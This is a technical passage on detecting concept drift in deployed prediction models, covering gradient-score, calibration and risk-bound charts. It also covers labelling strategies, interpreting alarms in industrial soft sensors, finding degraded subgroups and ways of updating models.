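The product e·t is a special case of a more general quantity. Many models give a probability (or a density) P(y | x; θ) for each outcome y, given the inputs x and the model's parameters θ. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, take each case with a known outcome and compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters:

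s = ∇θ log P(y | x; θ)

Statisticians call this the Fisher score. It gives the direction in which changing the parameters would have made the observed outcome more probable. While the relation between inputs and outcome holds, these gradients average to zero. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the gradient of their sum is zero:

0 = ∇θ ∫ P dy = ∫ (∇θ log P) · P dy

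The right-hand side is the average gradient.

For a linear model, Y = xᵀθ + ε, where the noise ε follows a bell curve with variance σ². The log-likelihood is −(y − xᵀθ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient is

s = (y − xᵀθ)x/σ² = e·x/σ²

Each component is the prediction error multiplied by one input. The input for an intercept is always 1, so its component is the error itself, and a gradient chart includes the chart of e. Now suppose the true parameters change from θ to θ + Δ while the model keeps θ. The error becomes xᵀΔ + ε, and the average gradient becomes

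E[s] = E[x xᵀ]Δ/σ²

This is non-zero for every change Δ, unless some weighted sum of the inputs is always zero. Zhang and colleagues show that the same holds for small changes in logistic regression and related models.

Correlated inputs make the components of the average gradient hard to interpret separately. If a model uses the two sensors as inputs and only the coefficient of sensor 1 rises, by 0.1, the components move in the ratio 0.1 to 0.09, as if both coefficients had changed. Multiplying the average gradient by σ²E[x xᵀ]⁻¹ corrects for the correlation and gives the coefficient changes, Δ = (0.1, 0).

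Zhang and colleagues fit the model to the first part of the reference data, compute gradients on the rest, and combine them with a MEWMA. They set the control limit at a high percentile of the resulting T² values. They estimate the covariance matrix only from the first part, because the rest is used to set the limit. For a large neural network, they suggest monitoring only some of the parameters, such as those of the last layer.

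An input shift can cause false alarms. If the plant settles around (3, 3) and the relation stays the same, the average of e·t stays at zero, but its standard deviation more than triples because t is larger. An EWMA of e·t with limits at three of its original standard deviations would then fall outside those limits on about 35% of checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also chart each unmixed component, which makes it easier to see whether the average has moved or only the scatter has grown.

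### Credit defaults before the 2008 crisis

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company. The model used ten inputs to predict whether a customer would default within nine months of opening the account. They fitted it to data from 2003 to 2005, used data from 2006 to set the charts' limits, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008. The gradient chart was consistently above its limit from about March 2007, while an EWMA of classification errors was not consistently outside its limits until about January 2008. A neural network gave very similar results.

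The ten-month lead is large, but it comes from one dataset and one crisis. The comparison also put the error chart at a disadvantage, because that chart used only whether the predicted class was right, not the predicted probability. The clearest change was a rise in the intercept, which means that customers with the same data had become more likely to default. A chart comparing predicted probabilities with outcomes could probably have detected that too. The intercept had also started to drift around June 2006, during the period used to set the limits, which may have delayed the alarm.

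### A control limit from the fitting data

Setting the limit from held-out data works badly when data are scarce. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, replace that step with a nested bootstrap, which lets the engineer fit the model to all n reference cases:

1. Fit the model to all n cases, and compute the mean and covariance matrix of the gradients.
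2. Draw n cases at random with replacement. About 63.2% of the original cases appear in the draw, and the other 36.8% are left out.
3. Refit the model to the drawn cases with the same tuning settings. Compute the covariance matrix of their gradients, and the gradients of the left-out cases, which stand in for future data.
4. Draw long sequences from the left-out gradients, run the MEWMA on each from a start at zero, divide it by √k, and compute T² at every check.
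5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The limit for check i is the value that a share α of all the T² values at that check exceed.

Refitting the model accounts for error in its parameters, and the sequences account for randomness in future cases. The control limit changes over the first checks and then settles, because a MEWMA that starts at zero varies less at first.

The correction k is needed because the left-out cases are a small sample whose mean gradient differs from the true one, which adds variance that real future data would not have. After the first checks it is

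k = (λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n) / (λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n)

With λ = 0.01 and n = 2,000, k is 1.25, so limits without the correction would be about 25% too high.

Wu and Apley tested this with 2,000 cases generated from Y = 16x + 5 plus noise, and a target false alarm rate of 0.001 per check. They used 100 refits with 200 sequences each, so 20 of the 20,000 values at each check lay above the limit. Over 50 repetitions, the false alarm rate stayed close to 0.001. The earlier method, which fitted the model to half of the cases and set the limit on the other half, had a false alarm rate above 0.06.

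Much of that gap comes from dependence between successive averages. With λ = 0.01, their correlation is about 0.99, so 1,000 held-out values give about as much information on their mean as five independent ones. That is far too few to locate a 99.9th percentile. Wu and Apley note that the earlier method suits much larger samples and is much more accurate at a target of 0.01.

In a detection test, half of the cases followed Y = 12x + 3 from case 201 onward. In a typical run, the chart raised an alarm at case 258. Another test used a neural network with four hidden layers and charted only the 33 parameters of its last layer. The false alarm rate again stayed near 0.001 or below, while the earlier method's rate was nearly 100 times the target in the low-noise setting. Computing the chart's limits took 3.2 minutes on eight processor cores.

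The procedure has three restrictions. It draws cases at random, so it assumes the cases are independent and does not suit correlated plant readings. It also uses gradients, so the model must be differentiable in its parameters, which excludes random forests and other models built from decision trees. It controls the false alarm rate per check, not the average run length. Because successive values are similar, false alarms come in clusters, and separate clusters should occur less than once per 1,000 checks.

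### Charting calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events occur. For example, among parts given a 20% chance of failing inspection, 20% should fail. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues chart calibration in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2026) using only the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so their method also works for random forests and for models whose internals the user can't see.

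The engineer first chooses a kind of miscalibration worth detecting. If the odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the altered odds are

a · (p/(1 − p))ᵇ

With a = 2, events are more common than predicted, and a probability of 20% becomes 33%. With b = ½, the model is overconfident, and a probability of 90% becomes 75%. For each outcome, the chart computes

W = log(probability of the outcome under the altered odds / its probability as predicted)

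and adds W to a CUSUM that cannot fall below zero. With a = 2 and a prediction of 20%, an event adds 0.51 and a non-event subtracts 0.18.

At every check, a computer simulates 5,000 outcomes from the predicted probabilities, uses them to update 5,000 simulated CUSUMs, and sets the limit at the 1 − α quantile of those CUSUMs. Before the next check, it replaces the CUSUMs that went above the limit with copies of the others. This keeps the false alarm rate the same at every check, even when the mix of predictions changes.

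In simulations by Franck and colleagues, charts with α = 0.005 ran for an average of 205 to 234 checks before a false alarm, close to the intended 200. When the true odds were twice the predicted odds, the chart took an average of 37 checks to detect this, with one outcome per check. This delay is somewhat optimistic because the chart was designed for exactly that change.

Franck and colleagues also trained a neural network to distinguish vehicles from animals in small photographs, leaving out birds and airplanes. The network's raw scores were badly overconfident. In a similar network trained on all types of image, a score of 99% corresponded to a true chance of about 66%, so they corrected the scores before monitoring. From image 3,501 onward, half of the images showed birds or airplanes, and a chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. The charts for more vehicles than predicted and for overconfidence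 detected the change, but the charts for fewer vehicles and for underconfidence did not, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of change to expect should run all four.

Calibration can also hold while the model gets worse. Suppose a model gives two equally common product grades the same 10% chance of a defect, and the true rates move to 5% and 15%. A tenth of the cases predicted at 10% are still defective, so the calibration chart shows no change. A gradient chart would show one if the grade were one of the model's inputs.

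### Testing whether the error exceeds the tolerance

Gradient and calibration charts detect changes that may be too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test directly whether the model's average loss has risen by more than the tolerance δ. They compute two bounds:

- U, an upper bound on the average loss in the reference period, from held-out cases
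- Lₙ, a lower bound on the average loss since deployment, after n outcomes

The alarm goes off when Lₙ > U + δ. The lower bound Lₙ belongs to a confidence sequence, so the chance that it is ever wrong, at any n, is at most a chosen value. A false alarm requires Lₙ or U to be wrong, so limiting each bound's chance of error to 2.5% limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. This holds even if the distribution keeps drifting.

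The loss must have known minimum and maximum values. Classification error does, but squared error does only if the outcomes and predictions stay within known limits. The cases must also be independent.

Among several kinds of damage tested on images of handwritten digits, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful by this criterion, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. In tests that added fog to small photographs, only the densest fog reduced the coverage of the model's prediction sets by more than the tolerated five percentage points.

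The guarantee makes the test conservative. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas with 1,000 held-out cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured reference error. With a tolerance of 5 points and a reference error of 10%, Lₙ must therefore exceed about 17.5% before the test raises an alarm.

Averaging over the period since deployment also dilutes late changes. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 outcomes and then jumps to 30%, the overall average reaches 17.5% only after another 6,000 outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* has the same problem because it also tests the average since deployment. One solution is to start a new test at every outcome and raise an alarm when any of them does. This guarantees only an average run length (the expected number of outcomes before a false alarm) of at least 1/α. *Sequential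 change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as changes to detect, and shows that smaller rises in loss take longer to detect on average.

### Late and selective outcomes

We can still use a late outcome to test the model, but only as it performed when it made the prediction. If outcomes take nine months to arrive, an alarm today concerns the relation between inputs and outcomes as it was at least nine months ago. When several outcomes arrive together, Wu and Apley recommend adding them to the chart in random order.

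Delays are harder to handle when they depend on the outcome. In the credit data, a default is known on the day it happens, but a customer counts as a non-defaulter only after nine months without a default. Zhang and colleagues dated each customer by the day the outcome became known. So on any date, the defaults come from accounts opened during the previous nine months, and the non-defaults come from accounts opened exactly nine months earlier. If the company opens more accounts every month, the share of defaults rises even though no customer has become riskier. Grouping customers by the month they opened their accounts, and waiting nine months for each group, avoids this bias but delays the evidence from early defaults.

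Some outcomes never arrive. A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted, and a factory that inspects only the parts its model flags never finds the defects the model missed. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 parts a week and 400 of these are defective. Inspecting only flagged parts gives an error rate of 20% and no missed defects. If inspectors also check a random 95 of the 9,500 unflagged parts and find one defect, it stands for about 100 defects. The estimated error rate is then

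(100 false alarms + 100 missed defects) / 10,000 = 2%

This correction works only if every case has a known, non-zero chance of inspection. It is also imprecise, because one defect among 95 parts is consistent with about 3 to 540 missed defects a week. The inspectors would need to combine several weeks of results before relying on it.

### How many labels a rise in error requires

Suppose a model predicts whether a batch will meet its specification, and its error rate in the reference data is p₀ = 10%. To detect a rise to p₁ with one test, the number of randomly chosen outcomes needed is approximately

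n = [z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where z_α is 2.33 for a 1% false alarm rate and z_β is 1.28 for a 90% chance of detection. For a rise to 15%,

n = (2.33 × 0.300 + 1.28 × 0.357)² / 0.05² ≈ 530

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Outcomes needed | Time at four outcomes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 5 weeks |
| 15% | 530 | 4 months |
| 12.5% | 2,010 | 17 months |
| 11% | 12,100 | 8 years |

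Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many outcomes. The plant in this example can't enforce a tolerance of one percentage point by counting errors, however good the chart is. These counts are minimums because they are calculated for a single test at a planned time and an exactly known reference rate. Checking after every outcome with a bound that stays valid at every check takes more outcomes.

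A soft sensor needs fewer outcomes, because each one shows how large the error was, not just whether there was one. If the errors are normally distributed, about 130 results, or about a month's worth, are enough to detect a rise in root mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.25 with the same false-alarm and miss rates.

### Which cases to label

When labels cost money, the engineer can choose which cases to label. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average error but contains few cases from small groups. If one product grade makes up 5% of production, 100 random labels include about five from it. Labelling 50 cases from that grade and 50 from the rest gives about ten times as much information about the grade. The estimated overall error is then 0.05 times the average error for the grade plus 0.95 times the average error for the rest.

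*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, a system that uses a clustering algorithm to divide the latest 1,000 cases into groups. An expert labels one case from each group. CDSeer keeps the newest 15 labels, spreads them to similar unlabelled cases, and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. A CUSUM-type test raises an alarm when the inspector and the deployed model disagree more often than before. The expert can label the cases in one session and may swap a case for one in the same group that is easier to label.

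For the three datasets with known shifts, the table compares CDSeer with the same test on fully labelled data and with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels when the model's confidence is low. Precision is the share of alarms that matched a real shift, and recall is the share of real shifts that triggered an alarm.

| Dataset | Fully labelled: precision / recall | ECHO: precision / recall (labels used) | CDSeer: precision / recall (labels used) |
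|---|---|---|---|
| Network routers | 100% / 50% | 14% / 100% (48%) | 71% / 100% (0.6%) |
| SEA (simulated) | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% (100%) | 62% / 80% (0.6%) |
| Sine (simulated) | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% (0.03%) | 48% / 80% (0.6%) |

CDSeer needs very few labels, but a third to a half of its alarms on the simulated data were false. Each of those datasets had only two shifts, so the recall figures are rough. On three other datasets, Pham and colleagues used the fully labelled test's alarms in place of known shifts, and 15% to 30% of CDSeer's alarms matched them. Disagreement with an inspector trained on 15 labels doesn't estimate the model's error rate. Replacing difficult cases with easier ones would bias such an estimate, because the model is most likely to get the difficult cases wrong.

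### Estimating error while waiting for outcomes

The hidden pilots gave a base station a noisy substitute for the outcome within each slot, but most models have nothing similar. For classifiers, a common alternative is confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives three parts a 90%, 20% and 40% chance of a defect and predicts the more likely result each time, its chances of being right are 90%, 80% and 60%, so its estimated accuracy is their average, 77%.

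This estimate is correct only if the probabilities are calibrated for the current cases. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a concept shift destroys calibration, and CBPE then typically overstates the model's performance. If parts with a predicted 90% chance of a defect are now defective only 60% of the time, the estimate stays at 77% because none of its inputs have changed.

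The paper also tested monitoring without outcomes, using about 590,000 card transactions and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in the fraud labels. A combination of signals detected every input shift and every mixture of input and concept shift, but not concept shift alone. Charting calibration as outcomes arrive checks the assumption behind CBPE, but only for transactions old enough to have labels.

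## Working out what an alarm means

An alarm means that a statistic has crossed its limit, and at least four problems can cause that. A sensor or other equipment may have failed, in which case it needs repair and the model should stay as it is. The plant may have entered an operating condition that the reference data did not cover, in which case the model should be extended using outcomes collected there. The relation between inputs and outcome may have changed, and then the model needs a refit. Or a laboratory value may be wrong, and repeating the analysis will show it.

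Choosing the wrong action can cause a second failure later. Suppose sensor 1 in the two-sensor example starts to read 1 unit too high, which raises the model's estimates by 0.71. A refit would lower the model's intercept by 0.71 and bring the error back to normal, so the error chart would stop raising alarms while the sensor was still broken. When a technician later recalibrated the sensor, every estimate would become 0.71 too low.

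The combination of charts that alarm narrows down the cause:

| T² | SPE | Prediction error | Usual causes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | One alarm | Bad laboratory value | Repeat the analysis |
| Quiet | Quiet | Repeated alarms | Changed relation, or a biased laboratory instrument | Check the laboratory, then refit |
| Alarm | Quiet | Quiet | New operating condition that the model can handle | Keep the model, collect outcomes |
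| Alarm | Quiet | Alarm | New operating condition that the model can't handle, or a fault that moves the inputs together | Find out which, then extend the model or repair |
| Either | Alarm | Quiet | Fault or new condition with little effect on the estimate | Inspect the inputs, keep the model |
| Either | Alarm | Alarm | Faulty sensor or process, or a new operating condition | Find out which, then repair or extend the model |

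An error chart with no alarm is evidence only if laboratory results from the same period have arrived. A sensor fault can also look like a changed relation. In an earlier example, an offset shared by both sensors more than tripled the error while T² and SPE hardly changed.

Alarms are hardest to interpret when the input charts and the error chart signal together, because the cause could be a fault, which needs repair but no model update, or a new condition, which needs only an update. Published rules differ on how to respond.

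### A rule that blocks updates during input alarms

Chen and colleagues treat an input alarm as a fault. In their rule for the distillation soft sensor, they estimate the model's coefficients from the latest outcomes and compare them with the deployed ones, because noise and faults can cause large prediction errors even when the deployed coefficients are right.

The estimate comes from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Here that quantity is the vector of coefficients β. For each new outcome y with inputs x, the filter calculates

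P = P_old + Q

K = Px / (xᵀPx + R)

β = β_old + K(y − xᵀβ_old)

and then reduces P to (I − Kxᵀ)P. P is the uncertainty of the coefficients, Q is how much they may wander between outcomes, and R is the variance of the measurement noise. The gain K determines how far one prediction error moves the coefficients. The filter starts from the deployed coefficients β_c, and the model mismatch index is

I = (β − β_c)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (β − β_c)

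where Λ is the covariance matrix of the differences. This is a T² statistic for coefficients instead of readings. Its control limit comes from a kernel density estimate over the fitting data.

This example uses the model that predicts t, with a noise variance of 0.04, and assumes for simplicity that every reading has t = 2. With Q = 0.005, the gain settles at 0.25, and ordinary noise gives the estimated coefficient a variance of 0.0033. The table shows how the filter responds, without further noise, when the true coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5 and when a single laboratory value is wrong by the same amount. The 99% limit for the index is 6.63.

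| Outcome | Coefficient after a real change | Index | Coefficient after one bad laboratory value | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 19 | 0.75 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 42 | 0.88 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 57 | 0.94 | 1.2 |

Three alarms together can distinguish the two cases, which one alarm can't. Chen and colleagues refit only after the index has exceeded its limit a set number of times in a row, and only if T² and SPE are both below their limits. If the index is still high once the plant is back to normal, they refit the model. They use the filter's coefficients only for detection, and fit the new PLS model to 20 recent samples and 20 samples spaced evenly through the original fitting data.

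The index does not fully separate noise from a changed relation. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles in the example, the variance of the estimated coefficient quadruples, and the index exceeds its limit on about 20% of outcomes even though the true coefficient is still 1.

Over the 750 test samples, the ten refits cut the root mean squared error from 0.750 to 0.644 and raised the share of variance explained from 61% to 71%. Recursive PLS, which refits at every sample, reached 0.630 and 72%, but with the unstable coefficients described earlier. Chen and colleagues chose its forgetting factor of 0.9 by grid search. With that factor, the weights of all past samples add up to only about ten, which is very little data for five coefficients.

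The mismatch index was also above its limit during the abnormal stretch when the rule blocked the refit. Chen and colleagues infer a fault during that stretch from the T² and SPE charts alone. They don't report what went wrong in the plant or what a refit would have done then, so we can't tell whether blocking it helped.

They also assume that every laboratory value is correct, because errors in those values are hard to identify. Requiring several alarms in a row protects against a single bad value, but a lasting instrument bias would cause a refit that builds the bias into the model. Measuring a reference sample of known composition, or sending half of a sample to another laboratory, would reveal the bias.

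### The opposite reading of the same alarm

Chen and colleagues list three causes of degradation: laboratory errors, drift in the modelled relation and process faults. They omit new operating conditions, although they attribute the soft sensor's loss of accuracy to conditions that the fitting data did not cover. If a new condition triggers T², their rule blocks the refit for as long as the plant stays in that condition.

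In *Learning, fast and slow*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini (2025) do the reverse for a simulated district heating network. They train an additional model for the new condition if the errors are abnormal and the inputs are unfamiliar.

The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of input. The heating model's inputs are the supply temperature, which the operator sets, and the heat demand of five customers. A leaking pipe would not directly change any of these, so unfamiliar values probably mean a new condition. The distillation soft sensor's inputs are process measurements, which either a fault or a new load can change.

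An engineer can use this difference by separating the inputs into settings and responses. Unusual settings with the expected responses suggest a new condition, and ordinary settings with unusual responses suggest a fault. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) builds this separation into an autoencoder that monitors test rigs carrying mixtures of air and water. The autoencoder receives settings and sensor readings but reconstructs only the sensor readings. A second, small network receives the settings and predicts a correction to the reconstruction. The monitor can then adapt to a new flow rate, but not to a change in the sensor readings that the settings don't explain.

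They compared it with an unadapted autoencoder and with adaptive batch normalisation, which recalculates some of the network's scaling statistics from each new batch of data, regardless of why the data changed. The table gives the F1 score for detecting three faults on one rig.

| Fault | No adaptation | Adapting to every batch | Adapting to settings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leakage | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
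| Air blockage | similar to the others | similar to the others | 0.94 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Adapting to every batch made the detector much worse at finding the air leakage, probably because it absorbed part of the fault. For diverted flow, not adapting at all was far worse. Neither always updating on an input alarm nor never doing so would have worked for both faults.

F1 scores need careful interpretation when faults are common. On a second rig, Sun and Fink's method scored 0.70 for detecting a blocked air line, compared with 0.43 without adaptation. But the fault was present for about two-thirds of the recorded time, so flagging every reading as faulty would have scored about 0.80.

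Unusual settings can also be a consequence of a fault. Sun and Fink count the measured air flow into the rig as a setting, and a leak could change it. Operators respond to trouble by changing how they run the plant, as they did during the bad episode at the ethylene plant in Oita.

### Whether the plant has settled

Another clue is whether the plant has become steady at its new level, which the separate level and step charts of slow feature analysis can show. Suppose a slow feature has a variance of 1 and a step variance of 0.02, and a load change moves it from 0 to 5 in ten equal steps. Once there, it adds 25 to the level chart for as long as the new load lasts. On the step chart, it adds 0.5²/0.02 = 12.5 at each of the ten steps, then its contribution falls back to its normal average of 1. If a sticking valve instead keeps pushing the feature up and down by 0.5, the step chart stays high.

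*Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) takes persistent alarms on both the level and step charts to mean that the plant needs maintenance. In one test case, the level charts alarmed throughout, but the step chart alarmed at first and then returned to normal. The paper interprets this as a normal change of operating condition. PCA no longer detected the deviation after the 200th sample.

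However, the paper calls this case "Fault #2", and a faulty plant can also be steady. When a sensor develops a constant offset, the level chart stays high and the step chart alarms only once, as it would after a quick load change. Fouling that moves the feature by 0.01 per reading adds only 0.005 to the step chart, so that chart never alarms. A normal step chart therefore rules out a continuing disturbance but not a constant or very slow fault. An alarm on the step chart is more useful. It is a good reason to postpone any update, because readings from a transition are poor fitting data whatever caused it. An engineer can wait to update until the step chart has been normal for a set number of readings in a row.

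*Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation* (2021) uses a different kind of stability, called cointegration, in which variables wander without a fixed mean but certain weighted sums of them stay steady. Many plant variables behave this way. For example, the difference between the two thermometers stays near zero while both readings follow the load. A break in such a relation suggests a fault. The method also updates these relations with every new normal sample to follow slow changes, so it could also adapt to the drift of a slowly failing sensor.

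### Checking the instruments

Charts can't always show whether an alarm comes from a faulty instrument or a real change, and when they can't, somebody has to inspect the plant. A contribution plot shows which group of related inputs to check first.

*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to describe a typical trap, mistaking a sensor fault for a model failure. After a sensor is replaced, a model's error rate rises gradually and persistently enough to suggest that the model is failing. Recalibration then reveals that the new sensor has a constant offset. Correcting the offset restores the original residuals, so the model needs no revision.

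Raynal and colleagues recommend choosing a check for which the competing explanations predict different results. Suppose two sensors that normally agree read 2 and 0. Sensor 1 may be reading too high, sensor 2 may be reading too low, or the two temperatures may really differ. More readings from the same sensors would not help, because all three explanations predict the same readings. A portable thermometer held at both places would show which explanation is right. Raynal and colleagues also insist that when a check fails to separate the explanations, the engineer should record it as inconclusive, and that "non-determined" is a legitimate result. No experiment has tested their framework yet, but this advice takes little effort to follow.

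The plant's records can also provide such a check. A log entry about a new feedstock or a changed production target suggests that the plant is in a new condition, and an entry about maintenance on one instrument suggests that the instrument caused the alarm. The system by Zong and colleagues automates this step by using a language model to read field records and correct a soft sensor's estimates, without changing the soft sensor. If the records are unclear, the signals conflict or the plant is too far from any known condition, the system reduces the correction or returns to the original model. The system needs usable records and assumes that the main operating condition does not change often within one interval.

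Returning to the original model is a sensible default when the cause is unknown. The estimates may be poor for a while, but the model does not learn a fault, and the engineer can still update it later.

### Finding the subgroup that got worse

An alarm based on average error does not show where the model fails. If the model has become worse for only one product grade, it may need a change only for that grade, and the grade is a clue to the cause.

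The simplest way to find which groups have changed is to keep a separate error chart for each known group. Ali, Cauchois and Duchi (2021), in *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model*, test many groups at once. For each new outcome in a group, they calculate the share of the group's reference errors that are larger than the new error. The group's p-value is twice the average of these shares. They then apply a correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that have not changed.

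This test remains valid even if the outcomes within a group depend on each other, but it is very conservative. To get a p-value below 5%, new errors must on average exceed 97.5% of the reference errors. If the errors follow a bell curve after a suitable transformation, this requires a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations, no matter how many outcomes are collected.

Ali and colleagues therefore add a more sensitive search for the worst region. They convert each new error into a standard normal score, add up the scores in each candidate region, divide by the square root of the number of outcomes in it, and subtract a penalty that is larger for small regions. Without the penalty, the search could easily pick a region because of a few unlucky outcomes.

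They also prove that no method can reliably recover a region if its scores have shifted by less than roughly

√(d · ln(n/k) / k)

standard deviations, up to a constant factor. Here n is the number of new outcomes, k is the number in the region, and d measures how complex the candidate regions are. With n = 1,000 and d = 1, this is 0.24 for a region with 50 outcomes and 1.0 for a region with five. Refitting the model for the region starts to pay off at about the same threshold, so a subgroup that is too small to find is also too small to refit.

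They tested the search on weekly COVID-19 forecasts for 3,140 US counties in 2021, with circles of neighbouring counties as the candidate regions. In mid-April it selected a region that included all of Michigan, where cases had suddenly risen. Averaging models fitted to such regions gave a median error of 0.786 times that of a forecast that repeats the previous week's value, less than 1% better than a single national model (0.791). Fitting to the counties with the largest errors, wherever they were, gave 0.823, about the same as fitting to randomly chosen counties (0.824). Large errors in individual counties are mostly noise, and grouping neighbouring counties averages some of it out.

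Finding the subgroup does not explain its errors. Raynal and colleagues list four explanations for persistent errors in a subgroup: its recorded outcomes are less reliable, its inputs differ from the fitting data, the model lacks a relevant input, or the model's latent variables merge cases that it needs to distinguish. They suggest verifying the outcomes independently, measuring the missing input, and testing an extended model on the same held-out cases.

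Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, automate part of this search in a method called SHIFT. Let Z₀(x) be the expected loss for input x in the old data and Z₁(x) the expected loss in the new data. For a subgroup A, the rise in average loss splits into

(E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A]

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new inputs. The part in brackets is the effect of an input shift within the subgroup, and the rest is the effect of a concept shift. The user chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest rise in loss that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the remaining data to test it, so the search itself does not create false alarms.

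If SHIFT finds a subgroup, it tests whether a change in one variable, or a few, is enough to explain the rise. It lists every variable that the test fails to rule out. With little data the test can rule out very few, so a long list may only mean that the sample is small. Finding the subgroup also takes a lot of data. In a simulation with 8,000 old and 8,000 new cases, SHIFT detected a concept shift confined to a subgroup in 56% of repetitions, compared with 6% for MMD.

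Singh and colleagues took a neural network that predicted who has public health insurance from Nebraska census data and applied it to Louisiana. Its accuracy dropped by 13.7% overall and by 19.4% in a subgroup containing half of the Louisiana cases. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a sufficient explanation. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables gave an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everything and 0.692 for the original model. The 95% intervals of the two updates overlap, so the advantage over full retraining is uncertain.

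Another example turned out to be a measurement problem like the one in the thought experiment. A model built at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmissions lost 6.1% of its accuracy at a hospital serving poorer patients, and 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of that hospital's cases. SHIFT listed the number of emergency department visits as the main explanation for both the input shift and the concept shift. When one variable explains both, its definition may have changed, since that would alter both how often each value occurs and what it means. Singh and colleagues checked the software that extracted the data and found that the two hospitals had counted the visits differently. Once they corrected the count, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss of accuracy from input shift in any subgroup.

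## Updating the model and its charts

Once an engineer has traced an alarm to the model itself, they still have to decide how much of the old model to keep. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) lists the usual schemes for soft sensors: recursive refitting, moving windows, ensembles, and just-in-time models such as the one Kim describes, which fit a local model for each estimate. An engineer can also refit the model on the whole archive, or keep it unchanged and correct its output.

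### What each method remembers

Recursive refitting updates the model with every new outcome and reduces the weight of everything that came before. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) gives the version for PLS, which needs no old records because the old model stands in for them in the fitting data:

X = [λP_oldᵀ ; X_new]

y = [λB_old Q_oldᵀ ; y_new]

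The semicolon stacks the first block on top of the second. P_old and Q_old are the old model's loadings, which link its latent variables to the inputs and the outcome, and B_old holds the coefficients between the two sides. Multiplying a row by the forgetting factor λ, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies its weight in a sum of squares by λ², so λ = 0.95 cuts the weight of past data by about a tenth at each update. After 50 outcomes, an old sample has 0.6% of its original weight. If the plant ran at one load all that time, the model retains almost no information about how load affects quality.

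A moving window fits the model to only the last n outcomes, so all data from a condition drop out once the plant has been away from it for n outcomes. A full refit uses the whole archive, but old data can outweigh recent data. A correction leaves the model unchanged and adds an estimate of its recent error to each new prediction. Adding a new model beside the old one keeps the old model intact, but requires enough outcomes to fit a model from scratch and a rule for choosing between the two.

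Any of these methods can learn a fault as if it were normal. Suppose again that sensor 1 reads 1 unit too high, which raises the two-sensor model's estimates by 0.71. Nobody notices for five days, or 20 outcomes at four a day, and then a technician repairs the sensor. The table assumes each method adjusts only the intercept.

| Method | Share of the offset learned before the repair | Outcomes needed to unlearn it |
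|---|---|---|
| Recursive refit, λ = 0.95 | 87% | 22, to leave a tenth of the offset |
| Moving window of 40 outcomes | 50% | 40 |
| Full refit on 735 old and 20 new outcomes | 3% | It stays, but hardly matters |
| Correction by the mean of the last five errors | 100% | 5 |
| New model beside the old | 100% in the new model, none in the old | None, if the old model takes over again |

If the relation between inputs and outcome had really changed by 0.71, the same percentages would be the share of the change each method had corrected. A method that follows real changes quickly therefore learns faults just as quickly, whatever the λ or window length. The full refit avoids learning the fault only because it would also miss a real change, unless the engineer drops or down-weights the older data.

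A separate model limits the damage best because the old model stays intact. A correction does the least lasting harm to the model, but like a refit it hides the fault, so the engineer should chart the error calculated before the correction is applied.

A fault can also end up in the charts. If the engineer rebuilds them from the five bad days, their reference means include the offset. After the repair, the SPE chart raises an alarm on 37% of healthy readings, the same rate at which the original chart raised alarms on faulty ones. Sun and Fink's air-leakage test showed a similar loss in practice.

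### A heating network that gains a model for each season

Boca de Giuli and colleagues combined a correction with separate models in their simulated district heating network. The model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. It predicts 17 temperatures and flows from the supply temperature and the heat demand of five customers. They trained it on one week of readings taken every five minutes.

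The update rule then works on batches of new data, such as a day:

1. Compute T² for the 17 prediction errors. If at least 99.73% of the values are below the control limit, change nothing.
2. Otherwise, compute T² for the inputs against the fitting data of each existing network.
3. If the inputs fit none of them, collect a week of data in the new condition and train another network.
4. If the inputs fit one of them, the process itself must have changed, so discard every network and start again.

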